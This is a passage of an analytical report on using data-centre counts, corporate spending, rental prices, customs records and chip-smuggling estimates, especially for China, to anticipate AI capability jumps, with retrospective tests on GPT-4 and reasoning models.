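When nobody has disclosed a site's chips, the compute estimate is much less reliable than the power estimate. Epoch AI then assumes that the site uses whatever chips its owner was buying a quarter earlier. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists three buildings with 79 megawatts each, but estimates 40,000 H100e for the first and 111,000 for the third, because Google's newer TPUs do far more work per watt. A wrong guess about the chips can therefore change the compute estimate more than a wrong guess about the power. In November 2026, Epoch AI cut its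 estimate for a Huawei site at Wuhu from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e after revising the mix of chips, while its power estimate fell by only 1%.

Construction gives more notice than any chip sales figure, but the schedules slip. In June 2026 Epoch AI published expected opening dates for the largest sites, some of which have passed. It expected Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, to reach 820,000 H100e on 21 June, but the campus reached that capacity on 19 October. It expected Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio to reach 1 million H100e by 1 October, and the latest estimate is 770,000. A site at Cedar Rapids, Iowa, was due to open in mid-November with 990,000 H100e, which would have made it the third largest in the world, but it is missing from Epoch AI's current top five. New Carlisle's four-month delay is longer than the three and a half months of warning that quarterly chip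 data would give in the first section's illustrative schedule.

### How much of the world the count includes

*US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported that Epoch AI's July count included more than 60 large sites, operating or under construction, with a capacity of about 12 million H100e, or roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. These figures are inconsistent with chip sales. If 12 million H100e were 27% of the total, about 44 million would have been running worldwide, but chip designers had sold only about 32 million by the middle of the year.

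One possible explanation is that the 12 million includes some unfinished capacity, though it can't include much. Epoch AI includes unfinished sites in its count of sites, but it records each building's capacity as zero until it believes the building is running. The 12 million certainly doesn't include everything planned. Globaia, a website that republishes the dataset, had a copy in early September that listed about 14 million H100e at that date and 64 million once every project is complete. The seven American Stargate sites alone should eventually have about 20 million. Some unfinished capacity may still be included, because the capacity that Epoch AI had expected in June to be running by 1 July adds up to only a little over 9 million H100e, though for fewer sites.

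The percentage is more likely to be wrong than the total. Epoch AI had calculated 26% for the end of March by dividing 5.2 million operational H100e by the 20.2 million sold through 2025. By mid-September, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put coverage at 44%, for 86 sites. A rise from 27% in July to 44% is hard to explain, because the researchers had looked for the largest sites first. Dividing 12 million by the roughly 25 million sold through March gives 48%. The July article, or the web page it relied on, probably combined a current total with an old percentage.

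On 3 December Epoch AI estimated its coverage at 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. That interval is too wide to infer the world total reliably from the tracked sites. If they held 15 million H100e, the world total could be between 19 million and 50 million. The tracked total also rises when researchers find sites that were already running. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*, which displays the same data, showed 96 sites on 18 November, up from 86 two months earlier. Of the 96, 76 were operating. To measure growth, an analyst would have to follow a fixed list of sites.

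An older Epoch AI dataset lists more than 500 GPU clusters and supercomputers but covers only 10% to 20% of the world's cluster performance, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology blog. The newer dataset covers more with a fifth as many entries because a few of its sites are enormous. The five largest have a total of 4.9 million H100e, equal to about 15% of all the computing power sold by mid-2026. Most of the capacity missing from the newer dataset is probably in data centres below 100 megawatts. This gap could matter even for a warning about the largest training runs, because a run may be split across several sites. Epoch AI notes that companies have already trained smaller models across several linked campuses, and that even a very large site may not work as a single cluster.

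Private firms may have better data. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes a data-centre model, also based partly on satellite images, that SemiAnalysis sells to companies.

### Spending, backlog and gigawatts

Companies commit money before they build, so their accounts might give even earlier notice than satellite images. The best-known figure is capital spending, the money a company spends on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers. BloombergNEF's *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed* (Arnold, 2026) forecasts that the 14 largest listed data-centre operators will spend close to $750 billion in 2026, up about 67% from a little under $450 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts growth in the hyperscalers' capital spending at a fairly steady 70% a year,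 and the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025 while spending grew at that pace.

For early warning of a jump, an analyst would have to look for departures from steady growth. GSFM's *AI Data Center Compute Capacity, U.S. Versus The Rest Of The World* (2026) notes that in July 2026 Google raised its planned spending for the year from $180–190 billion to $195–205 billion. At Epoch AI's rule of thumb of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, the extra $15 billion would pay for about 0.4 gigawatts, or 490,000 H100e at the density of the Abilene site. That is about 1.5% of the computing power that chip designers had sold by then. This estimate assumes that all the extra money went to AI data centres and none of it to higher prices.

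Capital spending includes ordinary servers, offices and, at Amazon, warehouses. Some of the AI spending also has little to do with advanced models. In early 2025, Meta expected most of that year's capital spending to go to its core business, which includes the systems that choose which posts and advertisements users see. Those systems run on the same kinds of chips as chatbots.

Backlog is the value of signed contracts that a company has not yet fulfilled. Google Cloud's backlog nearly quadrupled in the year to the second quarter of 2026, while its revenue rose 82%. The backlog's growth is a much stronger signal than the change in capital spending. But a backlog combines many years of payments, and it includes storage, databases and other cloud services as well as accelerators. A few customers can also dominate it. Converge Digest's *OpenAI Infrastructure Tracker* lists commitments by OpenAI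 of over $250 billion to Microsoft, $38 billion to Amazon and $22.4 billion to CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips. The Amazon contract averages $5.4 billion a year over seven years.

A contract can also enter the backlog long before any chips are running. In 2025, Meta signed a $14.2 billion deal with CoreWeave that runs to the end of 2031, or about $2.3 billion a year. According to CoreWeave's stock-market filing for the first quarter of 2026, two customers, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, brought in 45% and 20% of its $2 billion in revenue, and no other customer exceeded 10%. As Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) points out, Meta was therefore paying at most $200 million a quarter, about a third of the full rate. That amount would rent fewer than 70,000 H100e at the prices of the time.

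Gigawatts measure computing power more closely than dollars do, but companies count them in different ways. The developer of a Stargate site in Shackelford County, Texas, reports 1.4 gigawatts of IT power, which Epoch AI converts to about 2 gigawatts for the whole facility. Computing power per megawatt also depends on the chip. A megawatt of IT power supports about 750 H100e of Amazon's Trainium2 chips and over 1,200 H100e of Blackwells at Abilene. One announced gigawatt could therefore mean 540,000 H100e if it covers the whole facility and the chips are Trainium2s, or more than twice that if it covers only IT power and the chips are Blackwells. A hyperscaler's company-wide figure also includes servers not used for AI.

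Plans for who will use capacity also change. OpenAI had intended to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts but decided to put the added capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took an adjacent 900-megawatt site. A count of planned capacity in Texas would have stayed almost the same, even though the future user had changed.

### Owners and users

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (April 2026) estimated that five American hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the total. But OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. A surge in OpenAI's capacity would therefore appear in ownership data as growth at the companies it rents from.

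In September, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presented estimates of the chip capacity five frontier developers used at the end of 2025. The table converts these estimates into shares of the world's operating chips. The world total depends on how long chips take to install. About 16 million H100e were running if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two.

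| Developer | H100e used, December 2025 | 90% interval | Share of 16 million | Share of 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% | 13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% | 10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% | 8% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% | 5% |
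| All five | 6.13 million | | 38% | 51% |

The estimate for OpenAI has the best evidence because the company disclosed its power capacity, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI's new chips matched the mix Nvidia was selling. As a check, it divided OpenAI's reported cloud spending by rental prices. The two methods give similar figures for the end of 2025 (1.74 million and 1.64 million H100e) but differ more for the end of 2024 (384,000 and 506,000). OpenAI's compute therefore grew 4.5-fold in 2025 by the first method and 3.2-fold by the second. World compute roughly tripled that year, so it is unclear whether OpenAI's grew much faster than everyone else's or only slightly faster.

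The figure of 1.4 gigawatts for Anthropic, about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, comes from an OpenAI memo to investors. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. It may have added much of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips, or the memo may be wrong.

The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta depend even more on judgement. Google owned about 5 million H100e, of which perhaps 69% were running, and Epoch AI guesses that 46% of those served DeepMind:

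4.98 million × 0.69 × 0.46 ≈ 1.58 million H100e

The last factor could plausibly be anything from a third to two-thirds. Google disclosed that half of its AI compute went to its cloud business in 2025, but that half includes both DeepMind's models for business customers and chips rented to Anthropic. The researchers describe their assumed split of Meta's compute between advanced AI and advertising systems as "vibe-sy".

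Stock-market filings help a little. Nvidia says in its annual report that one "AI research and deployment company", which is how OpenAI describes itself, accounted for a meaningful amount of its revenue by renting from Nvidia's customers. Nvidia doesn't name the company or give a percentage. Alphabet, Google's parent, reports more useful figures each quarter under "Alphabet-level activities", which consist mostly of shared AI research and development. These cost $16.8 billion in 2025 and $5.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026, an annual rate 29% above the 2025 total. A sudden rise might show that DeepMind was increasing its research well before a new model appeared. But the item also includes salaries, legal costs and philanthropy, and it leaves out some research that Google ties closely to its products.

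### Why one developer's growth disappears in the total

Suppose a developer uses 5% of the world's AI compute and doubles it by installing new chips. If the world has 100 units, the developer goes from 5 to 10 and the world goes from 100 to 105. In general,

rise in the world total = developer's share × (growth multiple − 1)

A 5% rise in the world total is too small to notice. The stock grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, and at that rate it grows by 5% every 19 days. A rise that small is also within the error of the estimates, since the correction for Amazon's chips alone came to almost 5% of the total. The sales model's error for Blackwell chips was 15%, and a developer with a 5% share would have to quadruple its compute to raise the total by that much.

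Even this arithmetic overstates how much the total would change, because it assumes that the new chips add to the world's supply. When chipmakers are selling everything they can make, a developer gets more chips mostly by taking ones that somebody else would have used. In spring 2026, for example, SpaceXAI agreed to rent Anthropic its whole Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, which had about 300,000 H100e. That was equal to a quarter of Anthropic's estimated compute at the end of 2025 and about half of SpaceXAI's. The deal changed neither the world total nor who owned the chips.

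Totals will become more informative if a few developers come to use most of the chips. Epoch AI considers a case where two developers start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. Doubling their compute would then raise the total by 80%, which would be hard to miss. Frontier developers can currently grow faster than chip production because others still use much of the stock.

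Data on individual users avoid this dilution. If OpenAI had doubled its 1.74 million H100e, its new total would have been far above the top of the 90% interval. But the users explorer came out on 9 September 2026 with figures for December 2025. On the illustrative schedule, a developer that began pretraining in January on the chips it then had would have finished its model by the end of May. More tentative estimates had appeared on 20 May, but they would have given less than two weeks' notice.

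A developer can also move chips from serving customers to training, which leaves even its own total unchanged. In 2025 OpenAI used about half its compute to serve users and half for research and development. If it cut the share for serving users to a quarter, it would have 50% more compute for research and development. This would move about 435,000 H100e, more than all of Colossus 1. Satellite images wouldn't show the shift, because both kinds of work need power and cooling.

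Diverting compute from paying customers reduces revenue. OpenAI also has no operational control over the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's customers. Those chips may equal up to a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. But a developer may not need to take compute from customers. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Final runs can also be small compared with a whole fleet. Meta trained Llama 3 405B, a 2024 model that took about twice as much compute as GPT-4, on 16,000 H100s, which is less than 1% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. A company with a fleet the size of OpenAI's could make a training run several times larger by postponing some experiments.

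### Rental prices and idle capacity

Rental prices can change when a developer reallocates its chips, even if every total stays the same. A developer that moves chips away from serving customers has to serve fewer requests or rent replacements, and renting replacements raises the price for everyone. Prices are also published much sooner than company accounts.

The price of a one-year H100 rental fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to a little over $2 during 2024, according to Epoch AI. By August 2025 the price was $1.30 an hour on long contracts, according to a SemiAnalysis survey. A GB200, a rack version of the Blackwell, cost $3.30 an hour, also about $1.30 per H100e. Contract length affects these comparisons because customers pay less per hour when they commit for three years than for one.

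In spring 2026, Todd reported in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the price of compute had risen 30% in four months, after historically falling about 30% a year. At the earlier rate, it would have fallen 11% over those four months, so it ended about 46% above trend. This jump is much clearer than anything in the estimates of chip stocks. Epoch AI also found a rise of about 30% and thought OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause.

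It is less clear that the price gave any warning. One of Todd's possible explanations for the rise is a surge in demand for Claude Code and Cowork, Anthropic's tools for programming and office work. Anthropic's annualised revenue had risen from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. If customers were renting chips to run models that were already on sale, the price rose after the capability gain. Todd expects prices to keep following capabilities, because compute becomes more valuable as AI does more valuable work. Todd estimates that an H100, which cost about $2 an hour to rent, can run about ten workers at the level of GPT-5. If AI could fully replace a remote office worker, the rent might approach $50 an hour.

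Demand for training could push up the price of renting chips before a new model appears, but so could a memory shortage or a delay in opening data centres, so an analyst would need other evidence to identify the cause. If rental prices rose while developers' revenue and chip deliveries stayed on trend, it would be more plausible that developers were hoarding capacity for a large training run. In early 2026 their revenue was rising very fast, which suggests that the demand came from customers.

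The rental market also covers only part of the world's compute. Google can move its own TPUs from advertising to DeepMind without renting anything, and OpenAI mostly uses long contracts whose prices don't change from week to week. Futures, which fix the rent for a later month, are better suited to early warning than current rents because their price rises as soon as buyers expect a shortage. But they also don't cover chips that never reach the rental market.

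Utilisation, the share of installed capacity in use, would help show whether scarcity is real. AI data centres typically draw 60% to 80% of their power capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance, according to Epoch AI. An owner that moved from 60% to 80% could do roughly a third more work with the same chips. But power is only a rough guide to how much computing a site does, and a typical range without dates can't show whether utilisation is rising.

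## Counting computing capacity in China

Complete data on computing capacity is hardest to get for China. The estimates in the last two sections depend on company accounts, building permits and investor calls, most of them American, and outsiders have fewer such sources for China. They must rely on analysts' guesses for Huawei, the country's largest chip designer. Smugglers also bring in restricted American chips, and Chinese developers rent much of their compute in other countries.

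### Adding up the supply

In April 2026 ChinaTalk tried to count every accelerator that Chinese companies had bought, smuggled, made or rented.

| Source | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 0.46 million | 0.40–0.57 million |
| Smuggled chips | 0.45 million | 0.19–1.35 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 0.90 million | 0.56–1.10 million |
| Capacity rented abroad | 1.03 million | 0.60–1.80 million |
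| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

ChinaTalk is most confident about legal imports, because the sellers, Nvidia and AMD, are public companies. American export rules have limited what they can sell to China since October 2022. About 1.5 million H20s make up nearly half of the legal total. The H20 has a low rating in H100e, but ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 at running finished models, because it moves data to and from memory quickly. The total therefore understates how many users China's legal imports can serve.

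Huawei accounts for 78% of the Chinese-made total, with about 1.25 million Ascend chips. The range looks too narrow, because its top is only about 20% above the central estimate, while analysts' figures for Huawei's 2025 output alone differ by a factor of four. It is also unclear whether Chinese chips reach their advertised speeds.

Estimates of chip smuggling rest on little direct evidence. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, but thought the number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk started from that estimate to simulate smuggling in 2025. It raised its median from 240,000 H100 equivalents to 312,000 in response to the news that American prosecutors had accused employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of diverting billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips.

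Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates smuggling from both ends of the trade. At the export end, the cases that prosecutors and journalists have described come to about 282,000 H100e. Two cases make up almost 90% of this. One is Supermicro, and the other is Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 GPUs, of which Nvidia could locate about 86,000. Simplified, the calculation is:

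smuggled total = alleged cases × share that reached China ÷ detection rate

The detection rate is the share of smuggling that has come to light. Epoch AI draws on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud to estimate a median rate of 25%, with a 90% interval of 10% to 80%. If, for illustration, half the alleged chips reached China, the total would be 560,000 H100e at a 25% detection rate, 1.4 million at 10% and 180,000 at 80%. Epoch AI's full model gives 530,000 for this part of the trade.

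Epoch AI estimates smuggling at the Chinese end by multiplying the number of dealers by the chips each one sells, which gives about 700,000 H100e. Reporters found 70 to 100 dealers in 2024, but the assumed sales per dealer range from 204 to 12,000 chips a year. The combined estimate is 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Using that figure in ChinaTalk's sum would raise China's total to about 3 million. The two smuggling estimates overlap, but this is weak confirmation because both build on CNAS's model.

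Official records show very little of this trade. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation, searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026.

Rented capacity is the largest and least certain part of the total. Reporters have uncovered some deals. Tencent, for example, agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, or about 38,000 H100e, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Such deals were legal at the time. Chinese customers have reserved much of the capacity in South-East Asia for five to seven years. But cloud companies don't publish how much they rent to Chinese firms, and none of the four large American ones would tell ChinaTalk.

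King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100e. The lower figure is the sum of reported deals. The upper figure is a ceiling that includes everything on the world's rental market that American frontier developers had not taken. King thinks the true figure is probably near the lower end.

### Two methods and one answer

A day after the supply-side count, ChinaTalk published a different analyst's estimate, based on the work that Chinese AI systems do. It put the computing needs of chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, surveillance and other uses at 237,000 H100e running around the clock. Chips that serve users are idle part of the time, so at 55% utilisation this work needs 431,000 H100e.

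For training, the analyst started from the 2.8 million chip-hours that the Chinese developer DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model, added half for suspected under-reporting, and scaled up to the rest of the industry. This gave 298 million H100e-hours a year. If training chips run for four months a year at 80% utilisation, the work needs 128,000 H100e. The last step allows for chips in transit, in reserve or waiting between runs, by assuming that only 20% of China's chips are in use at any moment:

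(431,000 + 128,000) ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million H100e

The two analysts compared results only after finishing, and the match surprised them. But the 20% figure comes from conversations and common opinion. The estimate would be 5.6 million at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%. Idle Chinese chips are plausible, as ChinaTalk's *China's Weird Chip Surplus Explained* dates reports of unused computing centres back to early 2024.

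The calculation also seems to count idle time twice. ChinaTalk defines the 20% as the share of all chips doing anything at a given moment, but the figure it divides by 20% already includes idle chips. The chips at work would be the 237,000 H100e serving users plus an average of 34,000 in training. Dividing their sum by 20% gives about 1.4 million, which is half the published answer and below the supply-side range.

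Even without this problem, the close match would be mostly luck. If both methods were unbiased and both ranges were 90% intervals, the central estimates would fall within 5% of each other only about one time in eleven. The ranges overlap broadly, which is some evidence that China had millions of H100e rather than hundreds of thousands or tens of millions. ChinaTalk is confident only that its figure is right to within an order of magnitude, and the second analyst warns that both estimates may be wrong "in ways that happen to equalize".

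The Chinese government publishes its own totals. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports an official figure of 788 exaflops (788 × 10¹⁸ operations per second) at 16-bit precision for June 2025. A reader's comment under ChinaTalk's supply-side article cites a government speech that put the total at 1,590 exaflops by the end of that year. An H100 performs about 0.99 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision, so 1,590 exaflops equals about 1.6 million H100e if that total is also measured at 16-bit precision.

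That is close to ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million for chips inside China. But the official total doubled in six months, and the market researcher IDC had projected only 1,037 exaflops for the end of 2025. Either China added capacity extraordinarily fast or the government changed what it counts. Outsiders can't tell which, so the doubling would be a poor basis for a warning.

Later estimates are higher. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put China's compute at 4.6 million H100e in autumn 2026, including 1 million rented abroad. In November, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* lowered the estimated rented share of China's compute from over a third to about a fifth and put the rented amount at a little over 1 million H100e.

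But ChinaTalk also found that sites with probable Chinese tenants in Johor, Malaysia, and Batam, Indonesia, had added 0.7 million H100e of capacity between January and October. Together these figures imply that China was renting less than half a million H100e at the start of the year, so the April estimate of 1.03 million was probably about twice the true figure.

### What customs records show

Most advanced accelerators cross a border before anyone uses them, so trade statistics offer a way to locate chips without relying on their owners. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the AI Chip Imports explorer, which it launched on 27 October 2026. The explorer combines customs records from around the world with data on domestic production. An estimate of this kind rests on a simple balance:

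chips that stay in a country = imports − re-exports + domestic production

Customs records give dollar values, which an analyst must convert into computing power, as with Nvidia's revenue. Epoch AI finds that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including chips that China made itself. ChinaTalk's April total for China, which excludes capacity rented abroad, is 9% of the 20 million H100e sold worldwide through 2025. The agreement is encouraging, but the two results aren't fully independent because ChinaTalk took its Huawei figures from Epoch AI.

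Customs codes are a weak point because they mix accelerators with other goods. GPUs mostly fall under the ten-digit code 8473.30.1180, according to *GPU Market December 2024* (2024), but some countries report only six digits, and 8473.30 covers computer parts in general. Many accelerators are also shipped inside servers, which have other codes. According to the World Trade Atlas, its groups of AI-related codes can't separate accelerators from ordinary chips and PCs. *Trade in AI-Related Products* (Waugh, 2026) used a language model to sort the detailed American codes and found that AI-related products made up 23% of American imports in 2025. That category includes products for building and running data centres, so it is far too broad for counting chips.

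United Nations data treat Hong Kong and mainland China as separate customs areas, so a chip re-exported through Hong Kong can count as an export twice. The think tank AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?* also notes that the United States reported only 3% of the world's chip imports in 2023, far below its likely use of chips, because many chips enter the country inside finished machines.

Comparing two countries' records of the same trade can expose smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with smuggling. Selling the restricted chips is legal inside China, so importers may have had little reason to hide them from Chinese customs. If the servers in the $3.2 billion gap had the same computing power per dollar as those in the Supermicro case, they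 would total about 180,000 H100e. Epoch AI published this comparison in September 2026, more than eight months after the period ended.

Some national figures come out much faster. Taiwan's monthly data showed $1.87 billion of computer exports to Malaysia in March 2025, up 366% from a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. If all of these exports were AI servers, they would amount to roughly 100,000 H100e. But the servers could have been for Malaysia's own data centres, for Chinese tenants or for smugglers, and buyers were hurrying to get servers before a new American export rule was due to take effect. Worldwide datasets would help trace where the goods went next, but they take longer. The figures that the World Trade Atlas published in June 2026 ended in 2024.

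### Horinger from above

Satellite images can show when chips in China start running. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated capacity of 81,000 H100 equivalents, about 7% of that of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Contractors began clearing land in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*.

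Epoch AI dates each building's opening from visual clues in satellite images, such as the coloured traces left by spinning fans. In March 2026 there was water vapour over the first building but not over the second, which still had a crane above it. By 12 May the second had fan traces and cars parked outside, so Epoch AI marked it as operational. A third was operational by August, taking the site from 41,000 to 81,000 H100e in about three months.

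As at other sites, the compute estimate is less certain than the power estimate. Epoch AI assumes that the halls hold Huawei's Ascend chips and that operators have filled about 76% of the racks, a rate reported for the wider area. On those assumptions, Horinger has about 480 H100e per megawatt, compared with over 1,200 for the Blackwells at Abilene. The same 170 megawatts for computing equipment could instead run smuggled Blackwells totaling about 206,000 H100e, and the buildings might look the same from above.

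Horinger is also only a small part of the national total, and nobody has such a detailed record for most of the rest. For this reason, the Federal Reserve (2026) treats Epoch AI's data on Chinese clusters as a lower bound. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) also points out that a site's location does not establish who uses it.

### How much could stay hidden

One large build-up escaped export controls. Heim's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* reports that TSMC made about 3 million chip dies (the pieces of silicon that go into finished processors) for Huawei through a Chinese proxy company. These were enough to provide the computing power of about a million H100s, more than ChinaTalk later counted across all Chinese-made chips. The Huawei chips in that count contain about 1.9 million dies, since each Ascend 910C has two. Over a million dies must therefore have been in storage, failed in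 assembly or gone into chips that nobody counted. An analyst who counts only finished chips will miss China's stocks of dies, which pose the same problem as its undisclosed stocks of oil.

A secret surge in domestic production would also need memory. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculates that China's most advanced factories could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if they made nothing else. But high-bandwidth memory is scarce, so Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's own supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

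Smuggled and rented chips have no such limit. The top of ChinaTalk's 90% range is 2 million H100e above its central estimate. An extra 2 million H100e, more than OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, could therefore have existed at the time without putting the total outside that range.

A much smaller hidden cluster would be enough for a large training run. At the speed and duration assumed for GPT-4 in the first section, 100,000 H100e would perform about 2.8 × 10²⁶ operations, or 13 times GPT-4's total. A cluster of that size would add less than 4% to ChinaTalk's estimate of China's compute. If it used Blackwells, it would need only about 83 megawatts, and Epoch AI's coverage is thin for clusters that small.

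Operators can also divide chips among many sites. Quartz reports that Chinese firms planned to put more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in some three dozen desert data centres, an average of about 3,200 per site. Satellite images probably wouldn't distinguish such small sites from ordinary data centres. Analysts could learn of the plans before the chips were installed, but the plans didn't prove that the firms would get the chips.

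Discovery can also come too late. Prosecutors say $510 million worth of Supermicro's servers reached China in April and May 2025, but the case became public only about a year later. A model trained on those servers could have been finished well before then.

Analysts can find evidence of hidden hardware in finished models. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which found signs of Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese developers. The developers could only have rented or smuggled these chips. This is good evidence about who had the chips, but it comes too late to give early warning of the models' capabilities.

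Even an accurate total of China's computing capacity would give limited warning of capability jumps. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* describes two hypothetical countries, each with computing capacity equivalent to 2 million Nvidia H100 chips. One has 1.55 million chips and the other has 7 million weaker ones. Only the first can train the next generation of frontier models, because the second has slow memory and connections. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training as China, but that the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. It attributes much of the gap's small size to distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anyone predicting Chinese capability from chips alone would have expected a much wider gap.

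## Compute data before the capability jumps of 2022 to 2025

A fair test of compute data uses only the figures available at the time, and there were few of them. Epoch AI began tracking GPU clusters and large data centres in 2025, and its dataset of chip sales came out in January 2026. For most of the period from 2022 to 2025, Nvidia's quarterly accounts were the best regular measure of the global supply of accelerators.

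### GPT-4 and the chip surge of 2023

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. If the run took 90 to 100 days on about 25,000 A100s, as reported, it began around May, so the chips must have been in place by then. Some were probably running months earlier, because OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 on the same system as a test. ChatGPT, a version of GPT-3.5 adapted for conversation, came out on 30 November 2022, and GPT-4 followed on 14 March 2023.

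Nvidia's data-centre revenue barely changed during this period. The figures below for the earlier quarters are calculated from growth rates in Nvidia's later reports.

| Quarter | Data-centre revenue | Change on previous quarter | Published | At OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb–Apr 2022 | $3.8 billion | +15% | May 2022 | GPT-3.5 released |
| May–Jul 2022 | $3.8 billion | +1% | August 2022 | GPT-4 in training |
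| Aug–Oct 2022 | $3.8 billion | +1% | November 2022 | GPT-4 training ends |
| Nov 2022–Jan 2023 | $3.6 billion | −6% | 22 February 2023 | ChatGPT released |
| Feb–Apr 2023 | $4.3 billion | +18% | May 2023 | GPT-4 released |
| May–Jul 2023 | $10.3 billion | +141% | 23 August 2023 | |
| Aug–Oct 2023 | $14.5 billion | +41% | 21 November 2023 | |
| Nov 2023–Jan 2024 | $18.4 billion | +27% | 21 February 2024 | |

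These data would not have warned of GPT-4. The 15% rise just before the training run roughly matched the average quarterly growth of the year before. Three weeks before GPT-4's release, Nvidia reported the 6% fall and forecast total revenue of $6.5 billion for the next quarter, up 7%. Actual revenue was about $7.2 billion, so even Nvidia, which was taking the orders, had underestimated demand.

Nvidia's inventories were no better as a signal. They doubled to $5.2 billion in the year to January 2023, but gaming revenue fell by 27% that year, so an observer could easily have attributed the rise to unsold gaming chips. By October 2023, data-centre revenue had quadrupled since January, but inventories had fallen slightly.

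GPT-4's training cluster was too small to show up in total chip shipments. A count by the analyst firm TechInsights, reported by Data Center Dynamics, puts Nvidia's shipments of data-centre GPUs at 3.76 million in 2023 and implies about 2.65 million in 2022. GPT-4's 25,000 chips equal less than 1% of the 2022 figure. The count came out in mid-2024, more than a year after GPT-4. It would also have understated the surge in 2023, when the number of GPUs rose by 42% but data-centre revenue roughly tripled. *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, 2023) gave details of the cluster sooner, in July 2023, but this was still four months after the model's release.

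OpenAI used compute to predict some aspects of GPT-4's performance in advance. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it extrapolated from models trained with a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the compute. But those predictions required knowing how large the training run would be and how well OpenAI's methods scaled, and the public knew neither.

Chip orders surged after buyers saw ChatGPT and GPT-4. Some of the surge would probably have happened anyway, because the H100 had just entered full production, but Nvidia's February forecast suggests that demand for AI after ChatGPT made it far larger.

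GPT-4 is also a weaker test case than its reputation suggests. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), GPT-3.5 scored 118.6 in March 2022 and GPT-4 scored 125.8 a year later, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. That seven-point gain is in line with the pace of about eight points a year that Epoch AI found before April 2024. The two models' confidence intervals overlap, and Epoch AI warns against relying on scores from before 2023, so GPT-4 could have been well above trend or well below it. ChatGPT was mainly a jump in public use, since its underlying model, GPT-3.5, had been available for months.

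### Reasoning models

The second episode is a much clearer capability jump. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, in September 2024 and the full o1 on 5 December. Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning to work through a problem in many written steps before answering.

In Epoch AI's table, the best ECI score rose from 130.0 in June 2024 to 142.7 six months later, when o1 came out. This rise of almost 13 points, compared with the four expected at eight points a year, was far beyond the illustrative three-point margin in the first section.

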